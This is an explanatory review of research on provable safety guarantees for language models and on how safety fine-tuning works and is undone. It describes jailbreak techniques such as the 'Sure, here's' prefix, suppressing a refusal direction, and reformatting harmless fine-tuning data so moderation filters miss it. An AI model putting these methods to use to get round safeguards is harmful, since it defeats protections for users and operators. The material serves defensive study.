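Gaussian noise can be added to pixel values but not to words. Small edits to text can also change the right answer, and a certificate that forced the same answer before and after such an edit would guarantee a mistake. For example, "Which cleaning products are safe to mix?" and "Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix?" differ by one word but need opposite answers.

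The number of possible outputs is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token replies, so a hundred noisy inputs might produce a hundred different replies, with no majority to certify.

The third difference is that a harmful request need not be close to a harmless one. An image certificate covers the area around a clean image. Someone who hides a harmful request inside a long story has no original prompt to stay close to, so certificates around ordinary prompts would not cover the story.

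A certificate can instead guarantee that a harmful request is still blocked after an attacker adds tokens to it. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a request that the filter recognises as harmful, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method is certain to block the attack. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker adds more tokens or rewords the request, and it depends on a filter that makes mistakes even on unaltered requests.

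### What a prefix cannot change

Another approach looks for limits in the model itself. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) compared three ways to steer a model without changing its weights. A prompt puts ordinary tokens before the user's text. A soft prompt puts vectors there, which need not match any token. Prefix-tuning inserts chosen vectors at every layer of the model. Any prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to both kinds of prompt.

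Vectors give more control over a model's output than tokens do. Each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary, used alone as a prompt, led to one fixed completion, producing 24,426 distinct completions in total. By varying a single vector, the researchers found 46,812 distinct ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

The limit comes from attention, the operation that lets a transformer, the usual design for a language model, combine information from different positions in the text. At position $i$ the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

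$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

The output at position $i$ is the average of the vectors at all positions, after a fixed transformation, using these weights. A prefix adds one more term to the sum at the bottom and leaves the other scores alone. If the prefix receives a share $a_i$ of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the same factor:

$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Suppose a word gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three other words. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix can change that. The output becomes

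$$t'_i = (1-a_i)\,t_i + a_i v,$$

where $t_i$ is the output without the prefix and $v$ is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix can therefore pull the output towards $v$, and the user's text affects only how strong the pull is. A longer prefix offers more directions, but the prefixes that Petrov and his co-authors examined made little use of them.

They tested this on small transformers that worked with lists of numbers. One model had learned to sort in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but the best prefix scored 0%. The model had learned to look for the smallest numbers first, and a prefix could not reverse that.

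Another model had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. With no indication of which task to do, it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a larger model trained on the same tasks, a prefix could also combine two of them, sorting the numbers and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% on counting how often each number appeared, which needed a skill the model had never learned. A small change to the weights of a similar model, with the same number of adjustable values as the prefix, reached 92% on the counting task.

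In a deep model the limit is less strict. The pull on one layer's output changes the next layer's input vectors, so it can alter that layer's attention. Petrov and his co-authors showed that this indirect effect is still more restricted than a change to the weights, but they did not prove that it rules out any particular task. A 2023 workshop abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the version revised in April 2024 says "potentially less expressive".

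### A transformer that a prefix can control completely

The wording may be softer because of a result the same three researchers had released two months earlier. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that one attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, given the right prefix. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the model needs more layers as the sequence gets longer. Greater accuracy requires a longer prefix but not a larger model.

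In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recalls wanting to prove a limit on prompting. He searched for a pair of functions that no single transformer could produce with different prompts, failed to find one, and then proved the opposite.

The construction uses attention to look up answers. The prefix stores sample points and the target function's value at each. An input attends most strongly to the nearest stored point, so the model outputs roughly the value stored there. For example, on a circle with points stored at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, an input at 10 degrees can give more than 99% of its attention to the point at 0 degrees. Storing a point at every degree, with sharper attention, would make the output more accurate.

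The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the attention. A prefix cannot change how the user's tokens divide their attention among themselves, but the lookup relies instead on how those tokens attend to the prefix. The results also cover different models. The first holds for any transformer's weights, including those of a model that can only sort in ascending order. The second shows that prefixes are all-powerful for some set of weights, which Petrov and his co-authors chose by hand.

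The second result does not depend on anything a model learned in training. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proved a similar theorem for one attention layer with random, untrained weights. The soft prompt has to contain the target function, and there is a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the width of the model. *Universal In-Context Approximation by Prompting Fully Recurrent Models* (Petrov, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) had already extended the idea to networks that read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention.

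For models that have learned from data, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a conclusion closer to the first paper's. It treats a trained network as a predictor that has learned a range of possible tasks and uses the prompt to infer which one it faces. On this view, no prompt can teach the network some new tasks, which require changing its weights.

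### What the theory implies about jailbreaks

Petrov, Torr and Bibi concluded from their first paper that if a prompt can bring out only skills a model already has, a successful jailbreak shows that safety fine-tuning has hidden the harmful skill without removing it. As evidence, they cited the text attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

The theorem does not establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. Zou's attack adds tokens after the request, and Petrov and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily hold for prompts placed there. An attacker in a chat also writes the request, so no fixed text limits what the model can attend to. The experiments used toy models, whereas a commercial chatbot has learned so many skills that combining them may be enough for most harmful purposes. The group later studied safety fine-tuning directly, which gives better evidence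 of what that training removes.

The universality theorem does not show that every chatbot has a jailbreak. Petrov says it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces models with the universality property. The proofs ignore rounding errors and the normalisation steps in real models, and they let the attacker choose vectors, whereas a chatbot user types tokens. An attacker who wants dangerous information would also gain little from a prefix that must already contain it. The theorem matters more for an attacker who knows what output they want, such as a command for an agent to carry out.

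The theorem rules out any proof that a model resists all prefixes merely because it is a transformer, since some transformers resist none. A guarantee has to depend on the model's particular weights or on something outside the model.

### Keeping a chatbot on topic

The group's own certificate comes from outside the model. Many companies need a chatbot for one subject only, such as health advice, and want it to refuse a request for help with tax fraud however the user phrases it. Emde, Paren and colleagues, including Torr, Bibi and Bernard Ghanem, designed a system called VALID for this purpose in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025). The method adapts earlier work by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues on preventing models from reproducing copyrighted text.

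VALID pairs a capable language model $L$ with a much smaller model $G$, trained from scratch only on text from the permitted domain. The small model never sees the user's prompt. For each request, the system does the following:

1. The large model proposes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The system calculates $L(y|x)$, the probability that the large model gives this exact answer to this prompt, and $G(y)$, the probability that the small model gives it without any prompt.
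3. If the answer has $N$ tokens, the system accepts it only if $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where the operator chooses $k$.
4. If the answer fails, the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in total. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

Call the whole system $M$. For every possible prompt $x$,

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The bound follows directly from the test. If an answer $y$ fails, the system never returns it. If it passes, $L(y|x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, and so is the chance of producing it on any one attempt. Over $T$ attempts, the chance is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$. This limit does not depend on the prompt, so the attacker cannot raise it.

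Suppose $k = 3$, so the large model can give each token, on average, up to eight times the probability the small model gives it. The system makes one attempt, and both answers below have 20 tokens.

| | Medical answer | Tax fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability per token, large model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average probability per token, small model | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Ratio (limit: 8) | 2 | 500 |
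| Result | Accepted | Rejected |
| Upper bound under any prompt | None (formula exceeds 1) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² |

An attacker can get the tax fraud answer accepted only with a prompt that makes the large model very unlikely to propose it, with an average probability of at most 0.008 per token. Ordering the model to repeat the answer word for word raises that probability and therefore the ratio, which makes rejection more likely.

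The small model only has to assign much higher probability to text from the permitted domain than to other text. It would give poor answers if used alone. In a toy task, a small model trained only on the permitted domain completed 60% to 67% of sequences correctly, compared with over 90% for the larger model.

### How tight the certificates are, and what they cost

Emde and colleagues tested three domains. They gave the small model only the permitted text and used other datasets as examples of forbidden answers.

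| Permitted domain | Large model | Parameters in the small model | Forbidden examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, other general text, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109.3 million | News on other subjects, plus the examples above |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Non-medical answers from SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset |

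They set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of good answers. In all three domains, 95% of the forbidden examples then had an upper bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, the median bound was 24 orders of magnitude lower than the large model's probability of giving the same text after an ordinary prompt.

The results were less consistent when the large model wrote the forbidden answers itself. At the same 10% rejection rate, the median bound was 33 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unprotected model gives the answer in normal use. But for one answer in ten, the bound was at least eight orders of magnitude above that probability.

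Stricter limits cost more good answers. With one attempt per question, keeping every forbidden medical example below 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting about 15% of good answers. Emde and colleagues also measured the cost on the PubMedQA benchmark:

| Limit for each forbidden example | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A question counted as correct only if the large model chose the right option and VALID accepted the dataset's own written answer. The scores therefore do not measure the quality of answers the system would write itself. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the share of good answers rejected at most settings of $k$, while raising the upper bound only fivefold. Extra attempts help only if the large model varies its answers.

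### One forbidden sentence or all of them

VALID's bound applies to one exact string, but a plan for tax fraud can be worded in countless ways, and an operator cares about the chance of getting any of them. A tiny probability for one wording is weak reassurance, because any particular long answer is improbable. Even a model that gives each token of a 100-token answer a 50% chance produces that exact answer with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰.

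Adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers of length $N$ gives

$$P(\text{forbidden answer of length } N \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N),$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the total probability that the small model gives to those answers. In the earlier example, $2^{kN}$ is about 10¹⁸. The small model would have to give all 20-token forbidden answers together a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ before this limit even fell below 1. Nobody can list all the forbidden answers to check. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable and report the largest bound among the examples in their test set instead.

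The difference matters in one of their own examples, a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹. The service receives about 315 million requests a year, so that limit is suitable for a single forbidden string. But if 1,000 such strings each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service could return about 315 forbidden answers a year.

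The small model also scores the answer without the question. "Once a year" is a good reply to a question about filing taxes, so a tax chatbot might also accept it as advice on how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its answer. An attacker might also ask the large model to begin its answer with a string of symbols that raises the probability the small model assigns to it. The bound still holds for the resulting answer, but because that answer is a new string, its bound may be higher than any in the test set.

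VALID works best when the permitted domain is narrow and harmful answers lie outside it. Advice to take a dangerous dose of a drug is still medical text, and the small model may not distinguish it from correct advice. Emde and colleagues say their method can probably "shush" a model but not align it. The method helps a general-purpose assistant even less, because a small model trained on everything the assistant may discuss would also assign high probability to many harmful answers.

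### Certifying a judge's verdict

Randomized smoothing can work with a language model if its replies are sorted into a few classes. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) made many copies of an image with random noise added and kept the typed prompt fixed. The vision-language model replied to each copy, and a second model classified each reply as harmful or harmless. If most replies were harmless, the usual smoothing formula gave a certified radius for that classification.

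They also describe two variations. For a robot, the classes can be its possible commands, such as opening the gripper. For ordinary questions, the judge can group replies with the same meaning, and the system returns a reply from the largest group.

The certificate always covers the judge's verdict, but it covers actual harm only if the judge is reliable enough. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time, assuming that it mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones as often as the reverse. If a judge instead passes 30% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, and 60% of replies are harmful, it labels 58% of all replies harmless. The system can then certify a safe verdict even though most of the replies are harmful.

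The experiments used LLaVA 1.6 as the vision-language model, Gemma 2 9B as the judge, and harmful prompts from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues' 2023 study of image jailbreaks. One of the prompts reported in detail could not be certified because the model mostly complied with it, and smoothing can protect a refusal only if the model usually refuses.

The method can work with far fewer samples than the 100,000 used in the group's image work, which makes it more practical. The average radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000. Certification on four graphics processors took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

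The certified radii are still small. At the noise level Seferis and colleagues used, even 10,000 unanimous verdicts give a radius of about 1.6 in ℓ2 distance. CroPA, the group's 2024 attack, had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which could move a 224 by 224 colour image by up to 24 in ℓ2 distance. Seferis and colleagues describe their method as a provable defence against state-of-the-art attacks, but an attack with that budget could go far outside the certified region. The certificate also does not cover changes to the typed prompt.

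CeTAD, which Xiangyu Yin and colleagues proposed in 2025, scores how far a reply's meaning is from a harmful or intended one, instead of classifying the reply as harmful or harmless. Smoothing then limits how much a change to the image can move that score. The guarantee applies only to the score, so its usefulness depends on how useful the score is.

Research in 2026 has moved towards other targets. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) concerns certificates for a network's internal representations, although a stable representation of an image would not stop a model from complying with a harmful typed request. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) concerns attacks that combine different kinds of change. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certification is best suited to separate components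 such as image encoders. Current guarantees largely do not cover how a model combines images with text, writes its reply or follows instructions.

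## 2024 to 2026: what safety fine-tuning changes and how later training weakens it

Petrov, Torr and Bibi suggested in 2023 that safety fine-tuning hides a model's harmful skills without removing them. In 2024 the group compared a model's weights before and after safety training and traced the refusals to a small update. Other papers studied how further training on a customer's own data affects a safe model. This training can make the model far more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the data is harmless. The group's papers explain this in different ways, and the harm they report after training on the same maths dataset ranges from 0% to 66%.

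### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Whether a request is harmful often depends on a combination of words. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language with this property, which let them control exactly what went into the training data. The authors came from Five AI, Oxford and several other institutions.

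A request in this language contains task symbols, which act like the verb "design", and text symbols, which act like its object. Each task symbol stands for a fixed rule that replaces each text symbol with another, so a request has exactly one correct answer. A grammar generates the text, and a task that is safe with text from one branch of the grammar can be unsafe with text from another.

Jain and his co-authors trained a small transformer on the language, taught it to follow instructions and then fine-tuned it for safety. In this last step, they trained it to still answer safe requests correctly but to respond to unsafe ones with a "null" symbol, which stood in for the stock refusals of real chatbots.

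They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes the refusal more likely. Unlearning also makes the harmful answer less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap between the two likelihoods, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before safety training.

### What the safety update does

Each block of a transformer contains layers that multiply internal vectors by a matrix of weights, $W$. Safety fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. Suppose a layer turns two numbers into three, its original weights always leave the third at zero, and the update affects only the third:

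$$W a = (a_1,\; a_2,\; 0), \qquad \Delta W a = (0,\; 0,\; 5a_2)$$

A safe request that reaches this layer as (1, 0) comes out as (1, 0, 0), with or without the update. An unsafe request that reaches it as (0, 1) comes out as (0, 1, 0) before the update and (0, 1, 5) after it. Later layers can turn a large third number into a refusal, but the weights that did the harmful task are still there.

Jain and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the last two blocks of their model. The safety update mostly wrote to output directions that the original weights could not reach (the null space of the transposed weight matrix). Further training on ordinary instructions did this much less. The safety update also had a large effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones, so the two kinds of request formed separate clusters in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated these clusters more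 than supervised fine-tuning did.

Such patterns don't prove that the update causes the refusals, but rescaling the update gives a better test. With the weights $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$, raising α above 1 made the model with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe requests, so the update seems to control refusal.

The output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests, measured by the size of the gradient. This makes sense because the right response to every unsafe request was the same null symbol. Attacks succeeded less often against models trained with DPO or unlearning, the methods that reduced this sensitivity most. But the group's 2017 segmentation tests showed that a small gradient can also hinder an attack without removing the inputs that fool the network.

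Similar clusters appeared in Meta's language models Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For these, the team compared the pretrained models with the chat versions, which had been trained to follow instructions as well as to refuse unsafe requests. The Llama results therefore can't separate the effect of safety training from that of instruction training.

### How jailbreaks avoid the update

In the three-number example, the update has a large effect only when a request's vector points in the unsafe direction. A disguised version of the same request might have the vector (0.99, 0.1), which makes the third number 0.5 instead of 5. The model may then answer as if the request were safe.

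Jain and colleagues used their artificial language to test several kinds of attack, each meant to make the model perform a task it had learned to refuse. Against DPO, an attack that blended safe and unsafe text succeeded 97.2% of the time, and one that paired a safe task with an unsafe one succeeded 31.5% of the time. Another attack used task symbols that were missing from the safety data but meant the same as familiar ones, much as a user might translate a harmful request into a language the safety data doesn't cover. The last used gradients to optimise vectors, as in attacks on images.

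Successful attacks produced internal vectors close to those of safe requests and barely triggered the update. But the analysis left out failed attacks, and a model that answers a harmful request has to treat it as safe at some point. A harder test of the theory would be to predict from the vectors alone which new attacks will succeed.

### One direction, or the first few words

Two outside teams had published accounts of refusal a month earlier. Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's internal vectors controlled refusal. Suppressing that direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

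This fits the results from the artificial language. After safety training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones. The number of directions is less certain, because in 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported several independent directions that each affect refusal.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued instead that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply begins by agreeing, the rest tends to be much as it would have been before safety training. The artificial language provides little evidence about this, because its refusals are null symbols, not sentences that could start one way and end another.

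Jain and Qi offer different explanations for a common jailbreak, which asks the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here's". In Jain's account, adding this harmless instruction makes the model represent the whole request as safer. In Qi's, safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, so dictating those words bypasses most of its effect. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different fixes. Jain's suggests adding more varied unsafe requests to the safety data. Qi's team trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and reported that this made several attacks less successful.

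### Safety and helpfulness in one objective

A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so developers also train for helpfulness. One established method scores replies with a separate reward model for each goal and uses reinforcement learning to raise their combined score. This is expensive, partly because scoring safety requires collecting harmful replies from the model being trained.

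Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, replaced this process with supervised training on existing pairs of replies. The method, BFPO, came from KAUST and Oxford. Each pair has a more helpful reply $y_h$ and a less helpful reply $y_l$. The labels $I_h$ and $I_l$ are 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it is not. BFPO combines them into one number:

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2} I_h - \tfrac{1}{2} I_l - \alpha$$

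Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives four possible values.

| More helpful reply | Less helpful reply | $g$ | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 | More helpful, strongly |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | More helpful |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | Less helpful |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 | Less helpful, strongly |

When both replies are harmful, training favours the less helpful one, because detailed help with something dangerous does more damage. The loss for each pair is

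$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_h)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l)} - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where π is the probability the model gives a reply, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability from a frozen copy, and τ sets how far the model should move. With τ = 1 and $g$ = 1, the loss is lowest when the model's odds in favour of the more helpful reply are about 2.7 times those of the frozen copy. With $g$ = −1, the odds should be 2.7 times lower.

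Zhang and colleagues proved that this loss has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies safety by helpfulness. The proof doesn't show how close a real training run gets to that solution, so they tested this by training Mistral 7B on 30,000 pairs about helpfulness and 30,000 about safety. The helpfulness score below comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model to compare replies with those of a reference system. A separate classifier labeled replies to harmful prompts as harmless or harmful.

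| Training method and data | Helpfulness | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.33 | 95.2% |

BFPO had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness but did not rank first on either. The closest competitor was IPO, a relative of DPO that, like BFPO, uses a squared loss. Part of BFPO's lead came from drawing equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples for each batch. Without this balancing and the shift α, its share of harmless replies fell to 88.8%, slightly below IPO's, although its helpfulness score rose to 15.59.

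BFPO also improved a finished chat model, Zephyr-7b-beta. Training on 1,500 harmful prompts raised its share of harmless replies from 62.9% to 88.8%, compared with 74.4% for DPO on the same data. A classifier, rather than people, labelled the training replies and also graded the results, so the model may partly have learned the classifier's quirks. The same classifier was used for DPO, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than either figure alone.

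### Harmless training data can undo refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that this could damage the model's safety training, whether the data was a few deliberately harmful examples or ordinary text. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) cite Qi's results for the chat version of Llama-2 7B. The model gave harmful replies to 16.1% of harmful requests after one pass through Alpaca and 12.1% after one pass through Dolly. Both datasets are general collections of instructions and answers.

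Studies report this share as the attack success rate, but "harm rate" is a clearer name when the harmful requests are asked plainly.

Businesses often fine-tune a model for a narrower task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. Eiras and colleagues tested seven datasets with definite right answers, covering school maths, common sense and general knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat for one pass over the data and used a classifier to judge whether its replies were harmful. When each dataset was in the format developers normally use for it, the rate of harmful replies stayed at 0% on a standard set of harmful instructions and fell below the original model's 19% on a second set, made up of harmful questions.

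But the data's format mattered as much as its content. The team rewrote the same harmless questions and answers in ways that encouraged the model to obey. For six of the seven datasets, at least one rewritten version raised the harm rate by 25 percentage points or more on the test instructions and by over 50 on the test questions. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the rewritten examples, compared with 70% of the openly harmful examples in Qi's study. A provider that screens only for harmful content could therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

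### Safety examples in the customer's format

A provider can mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data. If those examples look like ordinary chat while the customer's data follows an unusual template, the model can learn to refuse harmful requests written as chat but answer those written in the template. Eiras and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite the safety examples to match the customer's format, a method they call Paraphrase.

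They also tested it on GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service and PIQA, a dataset of everyday physical reasoning. They mixed in safety examples at a rate of 10%. The table shows harm rates on the harmful instructions.

| Safety examples | Usual format | Three manipulated formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 28% to 56% |
| Generic | 0% | 0% to 24% |
| Rewritten to match | 0% | 0% in all three |

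On Llama-2, mixing 1% matching safety examples into PIQA usually kept the harm rate below 5%. Under one manipulation, the rate stayed above 40% even when generic safety examples made up half the data. On a dataset that mixed all three manipulations, adding generic examples raised the harm rate from 7.5% to 27.9%, while adding matching ones instead lowered it to 0%.

The comparison with generic examples supports the explanation based on format, since both methods start from the same safety data. But Paraphrase made the model refuse more harmless requests than the other methods did, and it requires the provider to rewrite safety examples for every customer. Eiras and colleagues point out that an attacker might design data to mislead the rewriting model.

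### Smaller steps and averaged weights

The group also questioned whether fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data has to damage safety as much as Qi's results suggested. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the damage to poor training settings. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on Dolly, better settings cut the harm rate from 16.0% to 4.6%. They counted a reply as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase.

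The safer settings used a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, and larger batches, which make the direction of the steps less erratic. Kim and colleagues explain the result with a "safety basin", a region around the original weights where the model still refuses harmful requests. Large or erratic steps can move the model out of this region early in training.

Their second remedy keeps a running average of the weights and uses the average as the final model:

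$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after training step $t$, and the average $\bar\theta$ starts from the original model. If η were 0.999 and training took 1,000 steps, the original weights would still make up 37% of the average. Averaging lowered the harm rate to about 3% without any safety examples.

A fine-tuned model that stays close to a safe model tends to stay safe, so the important question is whether it still learns the new task. Kim and colleagues trained for longer at low learning rates and found similar scores on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following. But a chat model can already follow instructions before fine-tuning, so it could score well even if it learned little from the Dolly dataset. A test of a new skill, such as writing code in an unfamiliar language, would be more convincing.

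The choice of data also mattered, so training settings can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on Alpaca gave a harm rate of 18.5%, while fine-tuning on samples of the ORCA instruction dataset gave 0.2% or less, with a better MT-Bench score than Dolly produced. Kim and colleagues measured how closely each dataset resembled a set of safety examples. ORCA was the closest, but the similarity was so low for every dataset that the researchers doubted it could fully explain the difference.

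### Lost safety as forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusal as the old skill and the customer's task as the new one. The team, from KAUST and Oxford, adapted six of the many existing methods for reducing forgetting.

One method, called A-GEM, compares two gradients at every step. One comes from the customer's data and the other from stored safety examples. If they conflict, the method removes the conflicting part:

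$$g_{user} \leftarrow g_{user} - \frac{g_{user}\cdot g_{safe}}{\|g_{safe}\|^2}\; g_{safe}$$

For example, if the customer's gradient is (1, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), an uncorrected step on the customer's task would increase the safety loss. The correction changes the customer's gradient to (1, 0), so the step still improves the customer's task and, if it is small enough, leaves the safety loss unchanged.

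Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety examples together with the safe model's raw scores for every possible token. During later training, it penalises any departure from those scores. The scores hold more information than the refusals alone because they also record how likely each alternative was under the safe model.

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained the pretrained version of Llama-2 7B on 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and in some runs replaced part of that data with harmful requests and answers. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with three other methods: DER; learning without forgetting (LwF), which keeps the model's internal vectors close to the safe model's; and Lisa, an outside method that also uses safety examples. The researchers used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify replies as harmful or not.

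| Method | Harm rate, clean data | Harm rate, 10% harmful data | Harm rate, 30% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful data | Harmless requests refused, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Lisa | 0.0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

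DER outperforms the existing methods, according to the abstract, but with 10% harmful data Lisa had a lower harm rate on maths and on a programming dataset. DER did better on film-review sentiment, kept more skill at maths and programming, and held up better when the share of harmful data rose. On Mistral 7B, DER's harm rate was 7.1%, compared with 19.5% for Lisa.

LwF's harm rates with 10% harmful data may be a copying error, because on all three tasks they exactly match the rates the paper gives elsewhere for clean data. If they are correct, LwF looks like the best compromise at 10%, because it refused few harmless requests. With 20% harmful data, its harm rate jumped to 55.6%.

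Alssum and colleagues also reran two other outside methods on the data with 10% harmful examples. SafeLoRA, which corrects the weight changes, left harm rates of 24% to 72%. SafeInstr, which mixes in generic safety examples, reduced them to between 6% and 7%. Generic examples did much worse in some of Eiras's tests, but the two results may be compatible, because the harmful examples here were plain requests and answers, and the generic safety examples probably matched that format.

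Although Alssum, Ghanem, Torr and Bibi had all co-written the paper on weight averaging, this paper did not compare DER with that method or with Paraphrase, so its results don't show which of the group's remedies works best.

### Why the same maths data gave 0% and 66%

Eiras's team and Alssum's team each fine-tuned a Llama-2 7B model on ordinary GSM8K problems. One team measured no harm on the harmful instructions and the other measured a harm rate of 66%, though their tests differed in several ways.

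| | Study that found 0% | Study that found 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Meta's chat model | Pretrained model with the team's own safety training |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful requests | One standard set | Average over three sets |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 |

The starting model is the most likely cause of the gap. Meta put far more work into making its chat model safe than training on 10,000 examples involves, and lighter safety training may be easier to undo. But this is only a guess, because so much changed at once. Running both starting models through the same training and tests would show whether it is right.

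The 66% figure may therefore overstate the risk to someone who fine-tunes a commercial chat model on maths problems, and the 0% figure may understate it for a small developer who did the safety training alone. The harm rate in Alssum's tests also depended on the type of task. It was 6.2% with clean data about film reviews and 46.4% with programming data.

Forgetting could also mean either that the model no longer recognises harmful requests or that it still recognises them but no longer acts on that recognition. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss on harmful content keeps much the same geometric structure after fine-tuning, and suggests that safety behaviour has shifted to less influential parts of the weights. The group's results fit that view. Cutting DER's safety examples from 250 to 50 raised its harm rate on the maths data with 10% harmful examples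 only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Fifty examples seem too few to teach refusal from scratch, but they may be enough to keep an existing mechanism working.

### Merging safe and unsafe models

Developers can also combine the skills of several models without more training by merging their weights. The simplest method is to average the weights. If a safe model has weights $W + \Delta W$ and an otherwise identical unsafe one has weights $W$, the average is $W + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta W$. This halves the safety update, which would correspond to α = 0.5 in Jain's experiments. Real models differ in many other ways too, so the effect on refusals is hard to predict.

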